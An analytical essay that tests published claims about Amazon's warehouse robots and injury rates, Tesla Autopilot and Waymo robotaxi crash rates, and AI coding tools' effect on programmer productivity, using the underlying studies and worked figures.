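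Amazon gave figures to support its safety claim in October 2023, when it introduced a robotic system called Sequoia. The company said that in 2022, recordable injuries were 15% lower and lost-time injuries 18% lower at robotic sites than at other sites (Retail Brew, 2023). A recordable injury needs more than first aid, and American employers must log it. A lost-time injury keeps the worker off the job for at least a day. After a light-duty injury, the worker can't do the usual job but can still come in and do easier tasks.

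### How the robots change the job

In a traditional warehouse, workers called pickers walk the aisles to find what customers have ordered. In a robotic warehouse, pickers stand at workstations and robots bring the racks to them. The pickers take out the right items and put them in bins. Other workers, called stowers, stand at similar stations and fill the racks. The robots take over most of the walking and some of the heavy lifting.

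The robots also remove pauses from the work. Reveal found that Amazon expected pickers to handle about 100 items an hour before the robots came and up to 400 afterwards, or one every nine seconds. In December 2015 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, warned Amazon about repeated bending, repeated exertion and standing for shifts of up to ten hours at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey. It recommended extra breaks and rotation between jobs. A former senior safety manager at Amazon told Reveal that the company had "vastly underestimated" the effect on workers.

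### The first outside evidence

Reveal obtained Amazon's internal weekly injury figures for 2016 to 2019, covering more than 150 warehouses. It counted an injury as serious if the worker needed days off or restricted duties. Among the most common type of warehouse, which ships small and medium-sized items, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at warehouses with robots than at those without.

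Retail Brew reported that the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, also found higher injury rates at robotic sites. The coalition wants Amazon's workers to unionise, but it used data that Amazon itself had submitted to OSHA.

Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of "serious" and argued that the time it gives people to recuperate inflated the figures, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon executives also told senators and reporters that in 2016 the company began recording injuries much more thoroughly than other employers did. Either point might help explain why Amazon's rates exceed those of its competitors, but neither explains a gap between Amazon's robotic and non-robotic warehouses unless the company treated or recorded injuries differently at the robotic ones.

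A better objection is that robotic warehouses may differ from traditional ones in other ways, such as being busier or employing more newcomers. Reveal's comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the robots.

### Fewer lost-time injuries, more injuries overall

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) tried to isolate the effect of robots on injuries. They studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were 40% lower in robotic warehouses than in traditional ones, but non-severe injuries were 77% higher.

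The increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest around Amazon's Prime Day summer sale and the winter holidays. A permanent difference between sites, such as an older building, can't easily explain a gap that widens in particular weeks. The timing fits the researchers' view that a faster pace of work caused at least part of the increase. But Amazon also brings in seasonal staff for these periods, so inexperience may account for some of the injuries. Reveal found that robotic sites in one region each took on 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers before Prime Day in 2019.

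The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, people at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting", but some reported targets two to three times as high as elsewhere. Others wrote about burnout or "zoning out".

Reveal found that serious injuries were more common at Amazon warehouses with robots, while Burtch and colleagues found that severe injuries were less common there. Much of the disagreement comes from injuries that put workers on light duty. Reveal counted these as serious, but Burtch and colleagues counted an injury as severe only if the worker missed work.

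The change in the total number of injuries depends on both these percentages and how common each kind of injury was to begin with. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) gives injury rates for all of Amazon's American warehouses and delivery sites in 2020, and the table uses them as the starting point for a hypothetical warehouse without robots. The table's figures depend on the assumption that the 77% increase applies equally to light-duty injuries and to other recordable injuries that cause no missed work.

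| Kind of injury | Reveal's term | Burtch and colleagues' term | Per 100 full-time workers, without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | Serious | Severe | 2.6 | 2.6 × 0.60 = 1.6 |
| Light-duty | Serious | Non-severe | 3.3 | 3.3 × 1.77 = 5.8 |
| Other recordable | Not serious | Non-severe | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.1 |
| All recordable | | | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Total injuries rise by 30%. Serious injuries, as Reveal defines them, rise by 25%, from 5.9 to 7.4, even though severe injuries under the other definition fall by 40%.

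The starting rates are imperfect because Amazon's 2020 averages already include robotic sites. Other companies' warehouses could be used as the starting point instead. Lost-time injuries made up 46% of their total in 2021, according to figures in Frumin (2022), *Testimony of Eric Frumin*. With that share, total injuries rise by 24% and Reveal's measure of serious injuries rises by 16%. The total would fall only if lost-time injuries made up about two-thirds of injuries at a traditional warehouse.

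The definitions therefore explain why the two results point in opposite directions, but not why Reveal's gap was as large as 50%. The rest of the gap could reflect differences between warehouses that Reveal didn't adjust for, or its focus on one type of warehouse.

### When a lost-time injury becomes light duty

An employer can also lower its lost-time rate without preventing injuries. Reveal found that in 2019 Amazon introduced a programme called "temporary light duty", which gave injured workers tasks such as tagging photos on a computer. The safety director for robotic warehouses wrote that the programme could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%. Amazon's lost-time rate fell that year, but the rate of injuries requiring restricted work rose by as much.

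The programme can be good for workers, who keep their regular pay, but it makes lost-time injuries a less reliable measure of the robots' effect on safety. If robotic sites adopted it sooner or more fully than others, part of the 40% fall came from reassigning injured people. Reassignment couldn't explain the whole pattern, because moving an injury between categories leaves the total unchanged. In the table, lost-time injuries fall by 1.0 per 100 workers while other injuries rise by 3.0, so reclassification could explain at most about a third of the increase.

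The term "non-severe" is also misleading for many of these injuries. Going by the Strategic Organizing Center's counts for 2024, lost-time and light-duty injuries kept Amazon workers from their normal duties for an average of 52 days, almost nine-tenths of them on light duty.

### The Senate report and Amazon's reply

In December 2024, the Democratic-led majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* after an 18-month investigation under Senator Bernie Sanders. The report drew on 285 documents from Amazon and interviews with 135 workers. The staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses had nearly twice the recordable injury rate of other companies' warehouses each year from 2017 to 2023.

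Amazon objected that its warehouses are unusually large and should be compared with others of similar size. Its warehouses are much larger, averaging about 1,200 employees in 2021, compared with 167 at other companies. But in 2023 Amazon's warehouses had 6.5 injuries per 100 workers, more than the industry's rate of 5.4 at warehouses with more than 1,000 employees and 4.8 at warehouses of all sizes. By the committee's count, Amazon also employed nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, so the group it wanted to be compared with consisted mostly of its own workers. In delivery, Amazon had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers, below the industry average of 9.7.

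Amazon also emphasised that its American recordable rate had fallen by 28% from 2019 to 2023 and its lost-time rate by 75%. The committee agreed that the recordable rate had fallen but pointed out that 2019 was an unusually bad year. The rate had risen by 24% in the two years before, so the 2023 rate was only about 10% lower than the 2017 rate.

The sharpest dispute was over Project Soteria, an internal study that Amazon began in 2020. During the pandemic, the company had temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed targets and given them more time off. The Soteria team found that both policies reduced the risk of injury and asked to keep them. According to the committee, senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity and on-time delivery.

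Amazon replied that its economists had found the study flawed and that the company had never used it. It added that a judge in Washington state heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling weakens Soteria as evidence, but it decided only whether a regulator had proved its case and didn't address how robots affect injuries across the country. Burtch and colleagues' evidence on pace doesn't depend on Soteria. Amazon gave the committee none of its internal emails, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge why leaders rejected the proposals.

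Amazon argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have increased as deliveries got faster, and that they fell instead. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers. That may be correct, but it undercuts the argument, because if deliveries got faster without anyone picking faster, the falling injury rate is little evidence of whether faster picking hurts people.

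### Injuries since 2020

More recent figures again differ by measure. From 2020 to 2024, Amazon's lost-time injury rate in the United States fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers, while its light-duty rate rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The total rate fell by about 9%, from 6.6 to 6.0. In its 2024 safety update, Amazon called lost-time injuries "the most serious" and highlighted their decline. The Nation (2024) had pointed out that an earlier company report left out the light-duty rate, which was 5.1 at Amazon's warehouses and 1.6 at other companies'. An Amazon representative told the magazine that reporting categories are "subjective", which would also apply to the lost-time category.

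In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. If the starting point is the American rate of 6.6 in 2020, the target was 3.3. By 2024 the rate had fallen by 0.6 points, a realised ratio of about 0.2. Amazon reported that its worldwide recordable rate fell by 14% in 2025 and was 43% lower than in 2019. If the American rate also fell by 14% in 2025, it would be about 5.2 and the ratio roughly 0.4. Measured worldwide from 2019, the ratio is 43 ÷ 50 = 0.86. The American baseline seems fairer because 2020 was the last full year before the promise, although relaxed speed rules made that year's rate hard to improve on. On either baseline the promise was **partly met**.

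These company-wide rates don't isolate the robots' effect, because Amazon was also redesigning workstations, changing where workers store items and expanding light duty. Its comparison of robotic and other sites in 2022 is more relevant, but it has the same weakness as Reveal's. Many of Amazon's non-robotic warehouses handle large items, and if the company counted those, heavier lifting could explain some of the gap. The claim that robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries because of the robots can't be tested yet, since the best independent study ends in 2020.

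### The verdict

Wilke claimed that robots make the job safer. For the years that Burtch and colleagues studied, that claim was **met** on lost-time injuries but **reversed** on recordable injuries as a whole. Wilke gave no figure, so we can't calculate a realised ratio for either verdict.

The choice between the measures depends on how much worse a lost-time injury is than other injuries. At the starting rates used above, the robots add two to three other injuries for each lost-time injury they prevent, so they make the work safer overall only if a lost-time injury does more than two to three times as much harm as one of the others. That is plausible if the lost-time injury is a broken leg and the other is a mild sprain, but much less plausible if the other is a back injury that keeps someone on light duty for two months.

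## Tesla's driver assistance and Waymo's robotaxis

Tesla and Waymo have both cited crash rates, which are crashes divided by miles driven, as evidence that their technology makes driving safer. These rates depend as much on the mileage used as on which crashes are counted. Tesla's best-known figure proved unreliable once an outsider saw the mileage behind it, but independent researchers who studied Waymo got nearly the same result as the company.

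Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

### The 40% claim

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. Tesla said "the data is unequivocal" that Autopilot improves safety when a driver supervises it.

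NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its closing report said the cars' crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation" (NHTSA, 2017). Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the finding the same day (Fortune, 2017). For the next year and a half, Tesla cited the figure whenever another of its cars crashed, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. The statement came from a regulator using data Tesla had supplied, and it became a benefit claim when Tesla repeated it.

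NHTSA had compared the rates of airbag-deployment crashes in 43,781 cars before and after Autosteer was installed. It published the two rates without the numbers of crashes and miles used to calculate them. According to a footnote, the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on, so even a correct figure would not have shown how often cars crashed while Autosteer was in use.

### The missing miles

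Quality Control Systems, a statistical firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017 and sued four months later. NHTSA then refused the request, arguing that disclosure could cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". In September 2018 a federal judge found the arguments for secrecy unpersuasive. By the time NHTSA released the data that November, 641 days after the request, it had already begun to call its own assessment "cursory".

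*NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) showed that NHTSA had divided the earlier crashes by too few miles. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in the 10 million miles before a software update and 10 in the 10 million miles after it. The true rate is 1 crash per million miles in both periods. But if the records omit 4 million of the earlier miles and none of the crashes, the earlier rate appears to be 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 crashes per million miles, and the update seems to have cut the rate by 40%.

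To correctly separate the miles a car drove before and after its driver-assistance software was installed, NHTSA needed the car's odometer reading at installation. Tesla's records gave an exact reading for only 13% of the cars.

| Mileage at installation | Cars | Before: crashes ÷ million miles | After: crashes ÷ million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 ÷ 42.0 = 0.76 | 64 ÷ 52.8 = 1.21 |
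| Somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 ÷ 22.7 = 1.59 | 45 ÷ 63.2 = 0.71 |
| Unknown, with a reading only from afterwards | 14,260 | 15 ÷ 0 | 46 ÷ 78.4 = 0.59 |
| No reading, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer was there from the start | 14,791 | 3 ÷ 0 | 32 ÷ 41.5 = 0.77 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 ÷ 64.8 = 1.33 | 192 ÷ 235.9 = 0.81 |

The last row shows NHTSA's result, a 39% fall in the crash rate. It includes 18 crashes that happened before installation, in cars for which NHTSA counted no miles from that period. For another 8,881 cars, NHTSA ignored every mile between the last reading before installation and the first one after it. Those missing miles came to about 59 million, almost as many as all the pre-installation miles in the calculation. If they were split evenly between the two periods, the fall would shrink to 21%. If they all came before installation,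 the crash rate would have risen by 17%.

### Why the 59% rise is weak evidence too

In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This result avoids the missing-miles problem, but it comes from only 96 crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true rise could be anywhere from about 4% to about 140%. Nobody knows why Tesla had exact readings for these cars and not for others, so these cars may not be typical.

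Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that cars in this group with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, even though more driving should mean more chances to crash. Crashed cars may have covered fewer miles because they spent time in a repair shop, but the pattern could also mean that the data are wrong.

Other problems bias the whole dataset in different directions. A car wrecked before Autosteer became available never received it, so its crash is missing from the "before" figures, which makes Autosteer look worse than it was. But some of the early miles predate other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which makes Autosteer look better. NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas of the same model and year that never got Autopilot, but it didn't ask Tesla for that data.

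Insurance records suggest a smaller benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by insurers, found in 2018 that Teslas with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, but it found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

NHTSA (2024) was later much more critical of Autopilot. It reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings. These crashes show a serious danger, but without data on the miles driven with Autopilot, they don't show whether it causes more crashes than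 it prevents.

Tesla's 40% claim cannot yet be tested. The calculation behind it was wrong, but no outsider has adequately measured the true effect. Tesla had no good reason to call the evidence unequivocal.

### What Waymo claimed

In October 2010 Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving project, wrote on the company's blog that the technology could perhaps halve the 1.2 million deaths on the world's roads each year. He gave no date for this potential reduction, and the claim is **not yet testable**.

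Waymo's later claims were narrower and came with data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. According to the paper, this was enough driving to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, which are far more common than severe ones. It listed only one collision in which a Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle, and that one was simulated.

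Waymo then published results as its driverless mileage grew. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reported no injuries in the first million miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covered 7.1 million miles and reported a rate of injury crashes 80% below that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and reported a rate 79% below that of human drivers, with no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse.

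By June 2026, Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles. The company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. It reported 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or about 3 instead of 58.

News reports about robotaxis often omit mileage. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet expanded, while crashes per mile had fallen. A headline that gave only the increase in crashes would mislead readers as badly as Tesla's 40% figure did, but by making the technology look less safe rather than safer.

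### How the Insurance Institute checked

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, published the most thorough outside check in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that companies must file under a federal order, and took its figures for human drivers from police records in the same areas. Two of the three authors had earlier helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers, but Waymo did not pay for this study.

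The two kinds of record are hard to compare because they cover different crashes. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while drivers don't report roughly half of all crashes to the police. The researchers first reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that had no usable description, leaving 736.

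Researchers read the company's description of each of the 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded the cost of damaged sensors and the fact that the car belonged to a well-known company. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver by the end of 2024, and people had driven about 222 billion miles in the same areas, leaving out freeways:

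Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

The human figure counts each vehicle in a crash separately. This makes the comparison fair, because Waymo's figure also measures how likely one of its cars is to be in a crash, whoever caused it. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate (margin of error 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, at 0.28 against 1.49 (margin of error 68% to 89%).

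Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted. If they had included all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. But for Waymo's advantage to disappear, they would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

An error that large is unlikely. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model apply a similar test to the descriptions. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, Waymo's rate would still be about 61% lower than human drivers' rate.

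Waymo also supplied its own mileage, and overstating it would make its cars look safer than they were. The company reported 50 million miles. If its cars had actually driven only 16 million, they would have been no safer than human drivers.

### Results by city

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
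| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Austin's figure means very little, because one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate about half the human one. San Francisco's smaller difference may be because Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo says crash rates are generally higher in dense areas, so it adjusts the human rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report.

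These adjustments are reasonable, but they make a large difference. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo therefore reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Waymo also counts more of its own minor injuries, which makes its reported reduction smaller. IIHS found a similar overall reduction using a much lower human rate, which is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't depend on its adjustments.

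### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars drove on different streets from the average human driver. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Slow streets make severe injuries less likely, but they also have more junctions and pedestrians, so the effect on the total number of crashes is unclear. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results don't show how safe the cars would be on freeways or in snow.

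The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with that average is the right way to estimate what happens when it replaces ordinary driving. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver, although such a driver would need to crash 68% less often than average to match it.

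Comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for newer cars is a stricter test, because newer cars have better safety features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars over 25.3 million miles. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent.

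Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, which makes the injury figures look better because there were fewer people to hurt. If crashes involving empty cars had caused injuries as often as those involving occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injuries did.

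Robotaxis with a low crash rate per mile could also increase the total amount of driving. In San Francisco, ten ride-hailing cars had replaced only about three other cars by 2016. If robotaxis had the same effect, every 10 million Waymo miles would add about 13 crashes and prevent about 13 others. Injury crashes would still fall, with about 3 added and 5 prevented. Waymo would provide its full safety benefit only if its trips replaced the same distance driven by people, as when a passenger chooses it over an Uber.

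The evidence on deaths is limited. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's having none over that distance shows very little. Over 271 million miles, they would have about six. Waymo had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which suggests that fewer than six were fatal, but a difference this small could be chance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

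This evidence doesn't establish that robotaxis in general are safe. Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. IIHS judged 50 crashes involving Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, to be possibly reportable but couldn't calculate a rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an earlier comparison in San Francisco, used mileage filed with a California regulator and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

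Jang could include every company by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. In rear-end crashes, human drivers are as likely to strike another vehicle as to be struck. Driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them from behind. The pattern also held when Waymo was excluded, though few crashes remained. This suggests that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but not that they crash less often overall.

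Waymo's claim about injury crashes was **met**. The company claimed a 79% reduction, and Teoh and colleagues measured 81% over much of the same driving, so the realised ratio was about 1.0. Correcting for empty cars would lower the ratio to about 0.9. The verdict applies only to Waymo, on surface streets in the cities it served.

### Right about safety, wrong about timing

The industry's forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive were much worse. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Phoenix launch came three years after the date Brin had predicted.

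Musk's forecast was further off. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and it had none. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Both forecasts were **not met**, like Lyft's forecast about self-driving rides.

Missing a launch date may have helped Waymo's safety record, because a company that waits until its cars are ready, and then adds one city at a time, will tend to launch late and operate safely. Waymo could decide where and when its cars drove, but not how long the engineering would take.

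The delay still matters to the public because the benefit depends on how many miles the cars drive as well as on their crash rate. In 2024 Waymo drove about one mile for every 2,100 that people drove on comparable roads in its four cities. Even if each of those miles replaced one driven by a person, an 81% reduction in injury crashes per mile would have cut the total on those roads by only about 0.04%. A city that put off building safer junctions in 2012 because it expected self-driving cars by 2017 would have lost far more than it gained, even though Waymo's cars turned out to be safer than human drivers.

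## AI coding tools and faster work

In September 2022 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores programmers' code, announced that its AI tool Copilot made programmers much faster. Copilot, which suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed, had gone on general release that June. GitHub's *Research* (2022) reported that developers took an average of 71 minutes to finish a programming task with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, which the company described as "55% faster". The figures came from a randomised trial, so GitHub had a counterfactual, which Tesla's and Amazon's safety figures had lacked.

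### One task, 95 programmers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial in full. The team, from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, hired 95 freelance programmers online, most of them from India and Pakistan, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages. They started from skeleton code and could see the twelve automatic tests their program had to pass. Anyone who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and anyone who took more than 150 minutes earned $20.

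Copilot almost certainly sped up this particular task, but the test gives only a rough estimate of how much. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the margin of error for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%. The averages also leave out the 25 people who didn't finish, 15 of them in the group without Copilot, so the finishers in the two groups may have differed in skill.

The trial provides much less evidence about programmers' everyday work. Most professionals change large existing programs that other people also work on, and they seldom have ready-made tests that show when they are done. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this, and they did not measure the quality of the code. Basic web servers like the one in the trial also probably appear many times in an AI model's training data.

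The claim soon appeared without these limits. Peng and colleagues themselves noted that Americans in computing and mathematical jobs earned $464.8 billion in 2021, about 2% of GDP, and that a 55.8% gain across that whole group would noticeably affect growth. *Sea Change in Software Development*, a 2023 paper, used the result to make claims about the world economy. By January 2024, GitHub told businesses in *Research* (2024) that Copilot "helps developers code up to 55% faster", without mentioning the task. "Up to" normally means a maximum, as in Lyft's advertisements for drivers, but 55% was the average for one exercise.

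### Copilot at work

The largest trials in real workplaces found a smaller gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, which gave some of their 4,867 developers access to Copilot before others. The experiments began between September 2022 and October 2023. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (packages of code submitted for colleagues to review) a week, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, the only company with data on seniority, recent hires and junior staff gained significantly, but longer-serving and senior developers did not.

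The 26% increase applies only to engineers who used the tool, and 30 to 40% never tried it. If 65% of a company's developers use Copilot and each completes 26% more work, the company's total output rises by about 17%.

Microsoft supplied data and employed two of the six economists, one of whom had also led GitHub's original trial, so the measurement was not independent. If anything, Microsoft's involvement makes the result more believable, because the result is far below the figure GitHub was advertising.

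A smaller study in Norway found no clear gain. Stray and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, followed 25 users and 14 non-users at the technology department of the country's welfare agency for two years. The users had been more active than their colleagues even before they got Copilot, and their activity didn't change significantly afterwards. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But it shows that simply comparing users with non-users can overstate a tool's benefit when more active programmers adopt it first.

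### Slower, but convinced they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 that came closer to experienced programmers' real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When allowed to use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

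Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that an AI tool that lacked their unwritten rules could add little. Becker and colleagues cautioned that programmers working on something new, or in code they didn't know, might well be faster with the same tools.

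People don't always overestimate how much time AI saves them. In GitHub's trial, participants guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, which was too low. The group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average answer as the group that had used it. METR's developers also barely changed their estimate after months of work. In both trials, people seem to have reported what they expected of the tool, and they learned little from using it about how much time it saved.

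### The results in the same units

GitHub's "55% faster" is a fall in time per task, while the "26% more" from Cui and colleagues is a rise in output, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. Someone who needs 55.8% less time per task can complete 1 ÷ (1 − 0.558) = 2.26 times as many tasks in an hour, or 126% more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, nevertheless describes the second figure as about half of the first.

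| Trial | What the researchers measured | Time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Minutes to write a toy web server | −56% | +126% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Pull requests per week | −21% | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Hours to finish a task chosen in advance | +19% | −16% |

The conversion assumes that Copilot didn't change how many hours people worked or how much work went into a pull request. It also can't correct for the time developers spend in meetings, designing software and reviewing other people's code. If Copilot cut coding time by 55.8% but didn't speed up other work, someone who spent 37% of the week coding would save 21% of their total time. The first two results could therefore both be right. Google's trial of 96 engineers, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), tested a single task and still found them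 only about 21% faster, so the kind of task probably matters too.

Studies that count lines of code can mislead more seriously. In METR's trial, when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the developers wrote about 24% more lines per hour actually worked. A researcher who counted lines would have reported that AI made them about a quarter more productive, even though they completed fewer tasks per hour.

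Researchers have not agreed on a measure that would settle such conflicts. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 indicators of productivity in the research on coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They concluded that the tools can help, but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

### The control group that refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents, AI tools that carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026, along with reasons not to trust them. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both margins of error included no change (38% less to 9% more for the returning developers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones).

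Developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would save 2 hours out of 10, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low. It also struggled to time people who worked on something else while an agent was running.

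Some readers ignored these warnings. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) complained of posts announcing that new research had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten developers. In an outside reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated the speed-up at 6% across all participants and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

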